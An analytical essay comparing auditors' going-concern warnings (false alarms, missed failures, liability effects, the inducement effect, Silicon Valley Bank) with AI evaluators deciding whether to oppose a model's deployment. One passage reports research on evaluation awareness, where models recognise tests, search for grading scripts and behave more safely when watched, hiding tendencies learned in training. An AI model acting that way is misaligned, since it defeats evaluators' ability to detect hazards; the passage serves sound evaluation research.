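An auditor can miss fewer failures simply by being more cautious and warning more companies, but this also raises more false alarms. Hardies and colleagues reserve "accuracy" for missing fewer failures without raising more false alarms. According to *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*, smaller audit firms in the United States became more cautious after 2001, when auditors came under heavier scrutiny. They missed fewer failures but gave more warnings to companies that survived. The largest firms became more accurate, because they raised fewer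 false alarms without missing more failures.

Several studies have found that the largest firms are more accurate in general. Hardies and colleagues cite Lennox (1999) and Geiger and Rama (2006), who found that these firms gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer failures among public companies. In later work, *Auditor size and going concern reporting*, Berglund and colleagues argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had not controlled properly for clients' financial health. With better controls, they found that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) gave fewer false alarms than other auditors, but found no evidence of a difference in missed failures.

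Among the private Belgian companies, the Big Four had no advantage. They failed to warn in 71.8% of cases, and other auditors in 64.9%, but the difference disappeared once Hardies and colleagues allowed for clients' size and condition. Industry specialists did no better than other auditors, and experienced partners did no better than newer ones. The researchers suggest that Belgian auditors of private companies have little reason to compete on accuracy, since few outsiders read their reports and almost nobody sues them. A search of the Belgian press found only five lawsuits against auditors since 2000. If this explanation is correct, a large firm's skill does not produce better warnings unless the firm also stands to lose something when it misses a failure.

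Banks are a special case because a warning about a large bank could frighten depositors at others. Regulators and investors complained that auditors had been reluctant to warn about distressed banks during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. *Auditor Going Concern Opinions and Bank Systemic Risk* (Albrecht, Glendening and colleagues, 2020) examined 496 bank-years from that crisis and found that auditors were less likely to warn about banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. But this restraint reduced false alarms without increasing missed failures. This may be because governments tend to rescue such banks, so an auditor who expects a rescue is right not to predict a failure.

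John and Liu (2025), in *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure*, report much worse results for American banks from 2002 to 2023. Auditors gave 46 warnings, and in 30 cases (65.2%) the bank did not fail within twelve months. Of 156 bank-years that the study counts as followed by failure, 140 (89.7%) had no warning. The second figure is doubtful because the 156 bank-years come from only 22 banks, about seven each, and a bank cannot be within twelve months of closing for seven years in a row. The study seems to count years long before the closure as missed failures. It also treats buyouts and departures from the stock market as failures. The warning rate is more reliable, at under 1% of bank-years, compared with 16% of company-years in the data from Carson and colleagues. John and Liu also found that auditors with the largest share of the banking market in the client's state made fewer errors of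 both kinds, though this result depends on the same doubtful count of failures.

### Companies that failed without a warning

The most critical recent evidence comes from *Reward for failure*, a report by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues from the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield. They read the last audit report on each of the 250 largest publicly traded British companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only a quarter of the reports contained a going-concern warning or some other departure from a clean opinion. The rate was 38% for KPMG, 36% for Deloitte, 23% for PwC, 20% for EY and 17% for all other firms combined. Brackley and colleagues caution against ranking the firms by these figures, because KPMG and Deloitte had weaker clients and so had more obvious cases to warn about.

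Many of the failures were not obvious from the accounts. Only 40% of the companies had reported a loss in their last accounts, so an auditor who relied on the profit figure would have seen nothing wrong with most of them. The lack of warnings is harder to defend for companies that were plainly in trouble. Sixty-six of the 250 owed more than they owned, and auditors had warned about 26 of them. Of those 66, 39 were also losing money, and auditors had warned about 20. It is hard to see why the other 19 did not merit a warning, unless each had firm support from a parent company or a lender.

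The sample contains only companies that failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms British auditors raise, or how many more they would raise if they warned more readily. ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, objected that the report had ignored directors' role in company failures and the government's decision to halt audit reform. The government has since dropped the reform altogether, saying it would cost companies too much. In January 2026, investor and business groups wrote to the business minister, warning that dropping it made further collapses without adequate warning more likely, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

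Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example of a missed failure. KPMG signed a clean opinion on the bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, with no going-concern warning, and the bank collapsed two weeks later. KPMG's American head, Paul Knopp, said the firm had considered all the facts available when it signed, and that later "market-driven events" had brought the bank down (The Irish Times, *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, 2023).

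Minority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained KPMG's working papers and described them in *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025). The day before signing, the audit team completed a checklist of 64 events and conditions that can threaten a company's survival and answered "no" to every one. The subcommittee staff concluded that at least six applied. For example, the bank's chief risk officer had left in April 2022, and the post had stayed empty for eight months. Rising interest rates had also cut $15.1 billion from the market value of the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity. KPMG disputed five of the six and called the other a documentation error.

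A "yes" on the checklist would not have obliged KPMG to issue a warning, but the team would have had to write down why the condition did not threaten the bank. KPMG's lead partner had such an argument, which was that the American government backed the bonds, they were producing cash, and they would eventually repay their full value. That was true, but the bank could wait for repayment only if its depositors did not withdraw their money. In March they tried to withdraw more than $140 billion within 48 hours.

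Knopp's defence is reasonable on the timing of the run, which nobody could have known in February, but weaker on the underlying risk. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been pointing to the losses on the bonds since January, and the lead partner had sent his colleagues a newspaper article about them the day before he approved the checklist. KPMG points out, however, that the bank's regulators had also judged it unlikely to fail. The staff took no position on whether the audit broke any auditing standard.

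### What "error" means here

An auditor who states substantial doubt is making a weaker claim than a forecaster who says a company will probably fail, so the warning need not be right more than half the time. Brackley and colleagues say that the British equivalent does not mean a company is more likely than not to fail, and that auditors should set a low threshold for giving it. On this reading, a sensible policy will produce false alarms. Failures that come without a warning are more serious, and Brackley and colleagues would excuse them only in exceptional circumstances, such as when directors hid the facts or an unforeseen event caused the failure. Hardies and colleagues are more lenient and, like the PCAOB, do not treat a company's failure as proof of a poor audit.

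American rules make the threshold less clear. Under the accounting standard that managers follow, substantial doubt exists when it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts over the next year, but auditors follow a separate standard. Thomson Reuters' *Recent bank failures may indicate problems with going concern standards* quotes Marty Baumann, formerly chief auditor at the PCAOB, who called the result an "incredible inconsistency". In the accounts for 2016, PCAOB staff found that in 13% of cases auditors had reported substantial doubt when management had not. Auditors evidently issue warnings before bankruptcy is probable, since only 17% of the companies that receive a first warning go bankrupt within a year.

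A warning can also save a company. If a retailer's managers read the auditor's draft, raise new capital in response and the retailer survives, the warning counts as a false alarm, even though it had the effect investors would have wanted. For this reason, Hardies and colleagues use the word "misclassification" instead of "error".

A single company's outcome cannot show whether the auditor's warning was right. Researchers would have to take all the companies that auditors gave, for example, a 10% chance of failure and check whether about one in ten failed. They cannot do this because auditors do not state a probability when they report substantial doubt.

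## How likely must harm be before an adverse opinion is justified?

Even an evaluator who knew the exact probability of harm would have to decide how high it must be to justify objecting to deployment. That threshold depends on how much damage a missed failure would do compared with a false alarm. If a missed failure does twenty times as much damage, the evaluator should object once the probability of harm passes about 5%, although most objections made near that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary.

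### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability of serious harm p, the cost of a false alarm Ca and the cost of a missed failure Cb. A warning turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Ca. Silence has an expected cost of p × Cb. The usual rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for computer classifiers, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Warning is cheaper when p × Cb exceeds (1 − p) × Ca, which is the same as:

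p > Ca / (Ca + Cb)

Suppose a needless warning costs society $10 million in delay and a missed hazard costs $200 million (both figures are invented). The evaluator should then warn if the probability of harm is above 10/210, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance of harm, silence has an expected cost of $20 million and a warning $9 million, so the evaluator should warn. At 3%, silence has an expected cost of $6 million and a warning $9.7 million, so the evaluator should not warn.

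| Cost of a missed failure, relative to a false alarm | Warn when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that a correct warning costs nothing and prevents all of the harm. The first assumption has little effect on the threshold, which rises only to 5% if a correct warning also causes a delay that costs $10 million. The second matters more. If the developer's repairs prevent only half the harm, a correct warning saves $100 million instead of $200 million, and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

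### The evaluator's own costs

An evaluator's own costs can lead it to a different threshold. A false alarm may lose it a client, while a missed failure may bring a lawsuit or a fine. If the client is worth $2 million in future fees and a missed failure would cost the evaluator $6 million, its private threshold is 2/8, or 25%. When the chance of harm is between 4.8% and 25%, keeping quiet benefits the evaluator but leaves everyone else worse off. Conversely, an evaluator with little to lose from a false alarm and much to lose from a lawsuit will object to models that society would be better off having.

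An AI evaluator probably has more reason to keep quiet than an auditor with the same fees at stake. *There's No Place Like Home* points out that a failing company is unlikely to pay its auditor much in future, so an auditor who warns correctly loses little. An AI developer normally stays in business after a correct warning and can hire a different evaluator for its next model. If the evaluator in the example loses the client whether or not its warning is correct, its private threshold rises from 25% to 33%.

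For auditors, at least, a warning gives some protection against lawsuits. Steven Kaplan and David Williams studied 147 financially stressed American companies from a list of firms that had faced class actions between 1986 and 2009. According to W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), they found that investors were less likely to sue auditors who had warned, and that those auditors were less likely to pay a settlement above $2 million. It was less clear whether a warning made a court more likely to dismiss the case. Because auditors also warn more often when they expect a lawsuit, a simple comparison could hide the protection, so Kaplan and Williams estimated both effects together.

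### Auditors' thresholds move with their costs

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' financial risk from failing to warn of a bankruptcy. It made class actions against them harder to bring and generally limited damages to the auditor's own share of the blame. Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, describes research on 383 public companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. Auditors had issued warnings for 59% of those that went bankrupt before the act and 45% of those that did so afterwards. The fall remained after allowing for the companies' size and financial stress, and it was among companies under little stress, where auditors had the most room for judgement. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, found a similar fall across 694 bankruptcies up to 2001,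 and it was steepest at the six largest audit firms.

The act applied to the whole country at once, so some other change in the late 1990s might explain the fall. Differences between states provide a better test. California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 sharply restricted the right of outsiders, such as lenders, to sue an auditor for negligence. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) shows that auditors' warnings about companies in those two states fell relative to warnings about companies elsewhere. This is fairly strong evidence that auditors respond to liability. It does not show whether they became less accurate or merely less cautious, and the two studies of bankrupt companies cannot settle that either, because they include no companies that survived.

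After Enron collapsed in December 2001, auditors faced more lawsuits, more expensive insurance and closer scrutiny from regulators and the press. The share of bankrupt companies that had received a warning rose from 40% to 70%. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 bankruptcies from 2000 to 2003 to see whether weaker clients explained the rise. They found that changes in the clients did not explain all of it. Auditors also gave warnings more often than in 1991 and 1992, when the economy was at a similar stage of recovery from a recession.

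The increase did not last. Feldmann and Read (2010) studied 565 bankruptcies from 2000 to 2008 and found that the warning rate returned to its level before Enron. If auditors had become better at spotting failing companies, the improvement should have lasted, so much of the rise was probably extra caution while the profession was under public scrutiny. But some of it may have been real improvement, since the largest firms did become more accurate after 2001. Foster and Ward also found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required more extensive audit work, warnings became more useful for predicting which distressed companies would go bankrupt within a year.

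### Sanctions in Sweden

Swedish data allow a better comparison of caution and accuracy, because they cover surviving companies too. Swedish auditors rarely face lawsuits and worry more about their regulator, which can reprimand them or withdraw their licences. The regulator punished auditors for omitting a going-concern warning once between 2004 and 2008, and 37 times between 2009 and 2013. Sundgren and Svanström write in *Regulatory sanction risk and going-concern reporting practices* (2022) that they know of no case in which it punished an auditor for warning needlessly. The crackdown therefore increased auditors' risk of punishment for missing a company's failure without increasing their risk for a false alarm.

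Sundgren and Svanström compared 7,143 private companies that went bankrupt with 7,143 similar companies that did not. From 2009 onwards, auditors were about 8 percentage points more likely to warn a company that would go bankrupt, and 1.6 points more likely to warn one that would survive. But far more companies survive than fail. If 50 of 1,000 such companies fail, the change produces about four more correct warnings and 15 more false alarms. By the formula, the extra warnings are worth having if a missed failure does at least four times as much harm as a false alarm.

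Accuracy also seems to have improved slightly. Sundgren and Svanström measured how well a statistical model ranked failing companies above survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding auditors' warnings raised the model's score from 0.722 to 0.729 before 2009, and from 0.779 to 0.790 afterwards. They could not rule out causes other than the crackdown. The share of bankrupt companies with a warning was already rising before it, from 9.5% in 2004 to 14.7% in 2006, probably because auditors were getting used to a standard introduced in 2004.

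In November 2010 Sweden stopped requiring audits of very small companies, so these companies could respond to an unwelcome warning by dropping their auditor. The tougher sanctions reduced missed failures less among them than among companies that still needed an audit. AI developers can usually do without an outside evaluator too, so penalties on evaluators who miss hazards may have less effect than the American and Swedish figures suggest.

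### Rules and discretion in Belgium

Regulators can also try to set the threshold directly. From 2000, Belgian auditors had to check whether each client met two fixed financial and legal criteria. In *Rules Rather Than Discretion in Audit Standards*, Vanstraelen, Carcello and Willenborg (2009) found that auditors then missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms, especially for companies that failed both criteria. They concluded that the net benefit depended on the weight given to creditors, auditors, companies and employees. The rule mostly lowered the threshold, which helped creditors but did some harm to companies that would have survived.

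Belgium later replaced its own standard with the international one, ISA 570. Vandenhaute, Breesch and Kinnart (2024), in *The International Standards on Auditing and the Accuracy of Auditors' Going Concern Disclosures*, studied 30,339 annual accounts of stressed private companies around the change. False alarms fell by 8% and the rate of missed failures stayed the same, so accuracy improved overall, but the results differed between audit firms. The Big Four cut false alarms from 34% to 18% of surviving companies, but their missed failures rose from 65% to 72%, so they may partly have become less cautious. At other firms both rates fell, false alarms from 31% to 23% and missed failures from 58% to 50%. The figures for missed failures are less certain, because only 535 of the accounts belonged to companies that went bankrupt.

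Regulators tend to watch only one of the two errors. In its *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) welcomed a rise in the share of bankrupt companies that had received a warning and said it would like the rise to continue. That share would also rise if auditors had merely become more cautious.

### An AI example

Suppose that 2% of new AI models contain a serious hazard, such as a readiness to help an amateur attack a power grid. An evaluator's tests detect 60% of the hazardous models and wrongly flag 16% of the others. The 2% is invented, while the other two figures are close to American auditors' record with bankruptcies. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

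| | Tests flag a hazard | Tests find nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not hazardous | 157 | 823 | 980 |
| Total | 169 | 831 | 1,000 |

Of the 169 flagged models, 12 (about 7%) are hazardous. This is above the 4.8% threshold, so the evaluator should advise against deploying a flagged model, even though about 93% of these warnings will be false alarms. A model with a clean result has about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

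If a false alarm costs $10 million and a missed hazard costs $200 million, deploying all 1,000 models would cost $4 billion, and stopping them all would cost $9.8 billion. Following the test results would cost about $3.2 billion, roughly half from the 157 false alarms and half from the eight hazards that the tests missed. The tests are worth running, but they save only about a fifth of the cost of deploying every model.

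### Why the threshold is harder to set for AI

The example depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of models are hazardous, and nobody has a record of past deployments from which to calculate the real figure. If only 1% were hazardous, a flagged model would have a 3.6% chance of being hazardous, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the evaluator should let it through. With these tests and costs, a flag justifies a warning only if more than about 1.3% of models are hazardous. Above about 9.5%, the evaluator should warn even after a clean result, because the remaining risk would still exceed the threshold. Two evaluators with identical test results could therefore give opposite opinions because they assumed different rates of hazardous models, and a reader could not tell this from the results alone.

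Doctors face the same problem with uncertain diagnoses. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without further tests if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. The 1.3% and 9.5% figures are the equivalent thresholds for the invented AI tests if testing requires no money or time. The range between them narrows if testing requires either.

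People also disagree about how bad the harm would be, so an evaluator can use the formula to work out how bad someone must think a missed hazard is, compared with a false alarm, to support the warning. At a 7% chance of harm, anyone who thinks a missed hazard is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm should support it. People whose ratios are 20 and 1,000 can therefore support the same opinion without settling their disagreement. This requires the evaluator to publish a probability, or at least a range. A probability also makes the evaluator's record easier to judge. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends measures such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes) when it is uncertain how bad each type of error is, because these measures assess forecasts across many possible thresholds. Readers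 can score a yes-or-no opinion only at the threshold the evaluator used.

The 60% detection rate may be an overestimate if models can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once deployed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Some models searched during tests for files that might contain the grading script. Awareness also seems to change behaviour, since models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed it and less when they induced it.

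If awareness cut detection from 60% to 30%, the tests in the example would miss 14 of the 20 hazardous models instead of eight. A model with a clean result would then have a 1.7% chance of being hazardous. The chance that a flagged model was hazardous would fall to 3.7%, below the threshold. The evaluator might keep warning about flagged models and reassuring people about the rest, without knowing that its tests no longer justified either. Apollo avoided part of this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 by declining to give an assessment. Apollo wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they don't have to rely only on the behavior they observe.

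Concealment is harder to detect when an evaluator tests only the final checkpoint, because training may have taught the model to hide a tendency that earlier checkpoints showed openly. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess the training run itself. An independent reviewer could examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, and could build expertise on scheming by working with several developers. Apollo acknowledges that developers know their own training much better than any outsider, so a reviewer would still depend on their help.

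The chance of harm can also change after release. Britain's AI Security Institute suggests testing at several points in a model's life, such as when it outperforms the best earlier models during training, when the developer connects it to new tools, or when outsiders release software that lets users do more with it. An evaluator could reasonably put the risk at 3% in March and 6% in June.

### The case against a low threshold

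Critics of a low threshold can point out that holding back a new model for a month may also do serious harm, if the model would speed up medical research or help defenders repair software, and that nobody will trace this harm to the evaluator. These losses belong in Ca. Doubling the cost of a false alarm in the example, to $20 million, raises the threshold to 9.1%, so a 7% chance of a hazard would no longer justify a warning. This is a good objection to evaluators who count only the harm a model might do, just as the Swedish regulator punished only missed failures. It does not favour a high threshold in general, because with a possible loss of $2 billion the threshold would be about 1% even at the higher cost of delay.

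An evaluator can also reduce the cost of false alarms by asking for more testing before it opposes a release. Suppose it re-examines each flagged model with a second set of tests that has the same error rates but makes errors independently of the first. The second set would clear about 132 of the 157 harmless models, but would also wrongly clear about five of the 12 hazardous ones. At the original costs, this is worthwhile if the second examination costs less than about $2 million per model, including the cost of delay. The calculation does not hold if the two sets share a weakness. For example, a model that recognises one set as a test may well recognise the other.

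Another objection is that people will stop listening to an evaluator whose warnings are wrong 93% of the time. Being ignored does not in itself justify a higher threshold. If developers disregard half of all warnings at random, false alarms cause half as much delay and correct warnings prevent half as much harm, so the threshold stays at 4.8%. But each false alarm may also make developers less likely to act on the next correct warning, and an evaluator should count that loss as part of Ca. Ca should also include any damage the warning itself causes. *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) investigates this possibility for auditors.

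The evidence from auditing is only partly reassuring on this point. In Sweden, and in the United States after 2002, warnings became more informative even as auditors gave more of them. But readers may still skip informative warnings, and Swedish auditors warned fewer than 5% of the surviving companies in the sample. The AI evaluator in the example would warn about 16% of harmless models, so its readers would have more reason to tire of its warnings.

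## Do warnings cause the failures they predict?

Some warnings probably do cause the failures they predict, but nobody knows how many. Companies with a going-concern warning go bankrupt far more often than companies without one. This may be because auditors know about troubles that outsiders cannot see, or because the warning itself causes the bankruptcy (the inducement effect). Within a single study, estimates of the average inducement effect differ more than seventyfold, depending on how much private knowledge the researchers assume auditors have. AI evaluators face almost the opposite problem, because a developer who acts on an adverse opinion may prevent the harm, and then nobody can tell whether the opinion was right.

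### How a warning can bankrupt a company

A warning can cause a failure most directly through the company's loans. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, conditions the borrower must meet, and some covenants forbid the borrower to receive a going-concern report. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, expected this covenant to be more common where the borrower's credit was weaker and the loan longer. Suppose a chain of gyms owes a bank $40 million, due in 2030, under such an agreement, and in March 2027 its auditor states substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business. The chain has not missed a payment, but it is now in default, and the bank may be able to demand the whole $40 million at once.

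Many loan agreements are less harsh. Law360's *A Lender's Guide To Going Concern Qualifications* describes common exceptions for warnings caused by a debt coming due or an expected breach of a financial covenant. A lender may also prefer to renegotiate, since a bankrupt gym chain might repay only part of what it owes.

New loans also become more expensive after a going-concern opinion. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) found that companies paid about 1.07 percentage points more interest, or $428,000 a year on $40 million, and that lenders were more likely to demand collateral. The warning did not necessarily cause all of this extra cost. The study also found that going-concern opinions gave lenders new information about credit risk, and a lender who had learned the same facts elsewhere would also have charged more.

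Customers can react too. They may hesitate to buy a two-year membership from a gym chain that might close, which benefits its competitors.

### Why comparing failure rates does not settle it

Papakostas and colleagues examined 20,773 company-years of American public companies from 2000 to 2014, in which auditors gave 1,535 warnings. Of the 522 companies that went bankrupt within a year of the audit report, 282 had received a warning.

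| | Company-years | Bankrupt within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1,535 | 282 | 18.4% |
| No warning | 19,238 | 240 | 1.2% |

A warned company was about 15 times as likely to go bankrupt. (The 18.4% is far above the 1.7% in the data from Carson and colleagues, mainly because this sample has about a ninth as many warnings.)

Part of this gap reflects weaknesses that anyone could see, such as heavy debts, and researchers can allow for those. The rest is harder to explain, because the public data look the same whether or not the warning caused the failure. Two retailers might have identical published accounts, but one receives a warning and fails while the other receives none and survives. The first retailer's auditor may have read a letter in which the bank refused to renew the retailer's loan, in which case the retailer would have failed anyway. Or the auditor may merely have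 been stricter, and the bank refused to renew the loan because of the warning.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by assigning warnings at random, but no auditor could responsibly take part. Researchers can instead compare companies with similar debts, cash, share prices and credit ratings, as Papakostas and colleagues did. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016), an earlier working paper by some of the same researchers, used similar variables. Still, public data cannot reflect everything an auditor learns from confidential documents and conversations with managers.

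Economists sometimes address this problem with an instrument, which here would be something that makes a warning more likely but is otherwise unrelated to bankruptcy. Having an unusually strict auditor would qualify if auditors were assigned to companies at random. But companies choose their own auditors, and a shaky company may choose a lenient one.

### How much do auditors know?

Since they could not measure auditors' private knowledge, Papakostas and colleagues calculated how large the inducement effect would be under different assumptions about it. They worked in four steps:

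1. They estimated from public data how likely each company was to receive a warning and go bankrupt, to receive one and survive, or to go bankrupt without one.
2. They represented everything relevant that only the auditor knows as a single number, u. Bad news makes u higher, which raises both the chance of a warning and the chance of bankruptcy.
3. They assumed how widely u varies between companies, which the data cannot reveal.
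4. They found the warning effect that, combined with that assumption, reproduced the probabilities from the first step.

In the model, a company's chance of bankruptcy is Φ(b₁ + u) with a warning and Φ(b₀ + u) without one. Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve, and b₁ and b₀ depend on the company's public figures. Averaging each expression over all values of u gives the company's risk with and without a warning. The causal risk ratio is the first average divided by the second, and the risk difference is the first minus the second.

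The standard deviation of u measures how much auditors know that outsiders do not. Suppose a company's public figures imply a 1% chance of bankruptcy without a warning. Private news two standard deviations worse than average would raise that chance to 1.6% if the standard deviation is 0.1, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and about 10% if it is 1. The more auditors know, the more of the gap in bankruptcies their knowledge explains, and the less the warning itself can have caused.

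| Assumed private information | Spread | Average risk ratio (95% interval) | Average risk difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad news equally likely | 0.1 | 111 (40 to 279) | 10.0 |
| Good and bad news equally likely | 0.5 | 33.9 (12 to 92) | 4.1 |
| Good and bad news equally likely | 1 | 4.08 (1.8 to 9.8) | 0.7 |
| Skewed towards good news | 0.88 | 27.8 (9.7 to 75) | 2.8 |
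| Skewed towards bad news | 1.05 | 1.51 (1.1 to 2.5) | 0.3 |

The ratio depends on whether auditors' private information is mostly reassuring or mostly alarming, as well as on its spread. The last two rows assume a similar spread, but the ratio is 28 if the information is mostly reassuring and 1.5 if it is mostly alarming. A wrong assumption can make the estimate far too high or low. In one simulation where the true ratio was 3.1, Papakostas and colleagues got an estimate of 11.3 when they assumed that the variance in private information was a fifth of its real value.

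They conclude that at least some companies seem to go bankrupt because of a warning, and that auditors' private information would have to be extreme to rule this out. But a spread of 1 does not seem extreme. An auditor who learns that a bank is about to withdraw its support might well raise the estimated risk from 1% to more than 10%, and private news about a struggling company is probably bad more often than good. So the lower estimates seem more believable, and they fit better with *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction*, which found that warned companies were 20 to 56% more likely to go bankrupt once public information was held constant. That increase reflects both auditors' private knowledge and inducement, so if both raise the risk, inducement alone cannot have raised it by more than 56%. In the table, only the last row's average fits within that limit, though the samples and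 methods differ.

Papakostas and colleagues also calculate an E-value, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both warnings and bankruptcies to explain the whole association between them. The theme-park company Six Flags received a warning in 2009 and went bankrupt. Given its public figures, its estimated risk of bankruptcy was about 3.3 times as high with a warning as without. The E-value is R + √(R × (R − 1)), where R is that ratio, so for Six Flags it is about 6. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole association if it were six times as common among warned companies and made bankruptcy six times as likely. A bank's private refusal to extend a loan could plausibly have links that strong.

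### Why the ratios look so large

The average ratio of 111 is far above the ratio of 15 in the raw data because Papakostas and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual companies, and a very safe company can have a very large one. With a spread of 0.5, they estimate that a warning would have raised the risk of bankruptcy from 0.1% to 2.4% for Apple in 2001, and from 2.9% to 10.7% for the video rental chain Blockbuster in 2009. The estimated ratio is 247 for Apple and 4.2 for Blockbuster, yet the warning would have added over three times as many percentage points to Blockbuster's risk.

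Even the 247 depends on tiny numbers. The ratio of 2.4% to 0.1% is only 24, but the estimate averages the ratio over many plausible versions of the model. In some of them, Apple's risk without a warning is almost zero, which makes the ratio very large. No auditor warned about Apple that year, so the figure describes a situation far from any in the data.

The risk difference is more useful for judging harm. If the average difference also held for the warned companies, warnings would have caused between 5 and 154 of the 282 bankruptcies. But the average covers all companies, most of them healthy, and the effect on weak ones is probably larger. With the spread at 0.5, warnings raised the risk most for large, heavily indebted companies with a credit rating, from 7.3% to 19.3%.

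Papakostas and colleagues find this pattern reassuring, because heavily indebted companies have more covenants to breach and rating agencies tend to downgrade a company after a warning. But the pattern is weaker support than it looks, because in a model of this kind the same underlying effect adds more percentage points to the risk of a company that is already close to failure. Indebted companies might therefore stand out even if covenants played no part.

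### Warnings that save companies

The estimates also assume that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely. Papakostas and colleagues call this assumption uncontroversial, but a warning that prompts a rescue does make bankruptcy less likely. Hardies and colleagues call such a warning a "self-defeating prophecy".

Suppose auditors warn 100 companies. The warning pushes two into bankruptcy and leads the owners of three others to put in enough money to save them. The net effect is one fewer bankruptcy. A model that rules out rescues cannot produce this result, because its ratio cannot fall below 1 or its difference below zero. The intervals in the table all lie above 1, but for this reason they are not good evidence that warnings do harm on balance. When Papakostas and colleagues tried an older statistical model without this restriction, its estimates were negative for some companies, and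 they dismissed these as unreasonable. Some of those estimates may well have been errors, but it would not be surprising if warnings had saved a few companies.

The assumption also affects how to read the risk difference. If warnings never rescue companies, the difference is the chance that a company goes bankrupt because of the warning. If they sometimes do, it is that chance minus the chance of a rescue, so the difference would be zero if warnings ruined two companies and saved two others.

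### What studies in other countries found

The international evidence is mixed. In *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, Citron and Taffler (2001) studied distressed British companies with audit reports published between 1986 and 1993. Companies with a warning were no more likely to fail than those without, and three out of four warnings were not followed by failure before the next accounts appeared. Citron and Taffler concluded that financial distress drove both the warnings and the bankruptcies. This is good evidence against a large inducement effect. It also suggests that auditors did not know much that outsiders didn't, because otherwise warned companies should have failed more often even without inducement.

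Belgian researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* (2003) reports that warnings significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy. Hardies and colleagues cite a similar result for private Belgian companies, by Gaeremynck and Willekens, and suggest that private companies may be more vulnerable because they have fewer other sources of finance if a bank withdraws. That is plausible, but private companies also publish less about themselves, so their auditors have a larger information advantage over outsiders. Either explanation would lead to a wide gap in bankruptcy rates between warned and unwarned companies in Belgium.

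The same doubt applies to American research. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022) matched warned companies with unwarned ones at similar risk of distress and found that the warned companies were more likely to go bankrupt. The researchers think this confirms the inducement effect, although matching cannot remove differences that only the auditors could see. The gap in bankruptcy rates grew around the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002 but not during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. If lenders' reactions were the main cause, one might expect the gap to grow when credit was scarce. Better auditing would also explain the growth around 2002, since the largest audit firms became more accurate in those years.

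The timing of bankruptcies does not show whether warnings cause them either. *The auditor's going-concern disclosure as a self-fulfilling prophecy* (1999) followed 231 American companies after their first warning and found that the risk of bankruptcy was highest in the first year and then fell significantly. This pattern would appear if lenders reacted quickly to the warnings, but also if auditors were skilled at predicting failure, because they are asked to look about a year ahead. The weakest companies also tend to fail first, which leaves a stronger group of survivors.

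Dutch data put an upper limit on the effect. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman counted 2,716 warnings on accounts for 2012 to 2018. Only 213 of the companies (7.8%) went bankrupt within three years of the date of the accounts, and that is the most bankruptcies the warnings could have caused in that time. Bosman concludes that fears of a strong effect are probably overstated. But he had no comparison group, so he could not tell how many of the 213 would have failed anyway.

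### Auditors who fear causing a failure

An auditor who believes in the inducement effect may hold back a warning even if the effect is small. Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, tested how people respond to the effect in a laboratory game. The player acting as auditor told the client whether the evidence pointed to survival and which opinion to expect. The client could then switch auditors to try to avoid a warning. When the rules made a warning increase the chance of failure, auditors gave fewer warnings and clients switched more often, especially if the evidence predicted survival poorly. The players were responding to an effect that was real in the game, so the experiment does not show that working auditors correctly judge how much a warning raises a client's risk of failure.

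Experience may make auditors less afraid that a warning will cause the failure it predicts. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* describes a laboratory experiment in which European auditors with more experience of the specific task had less of this fear.

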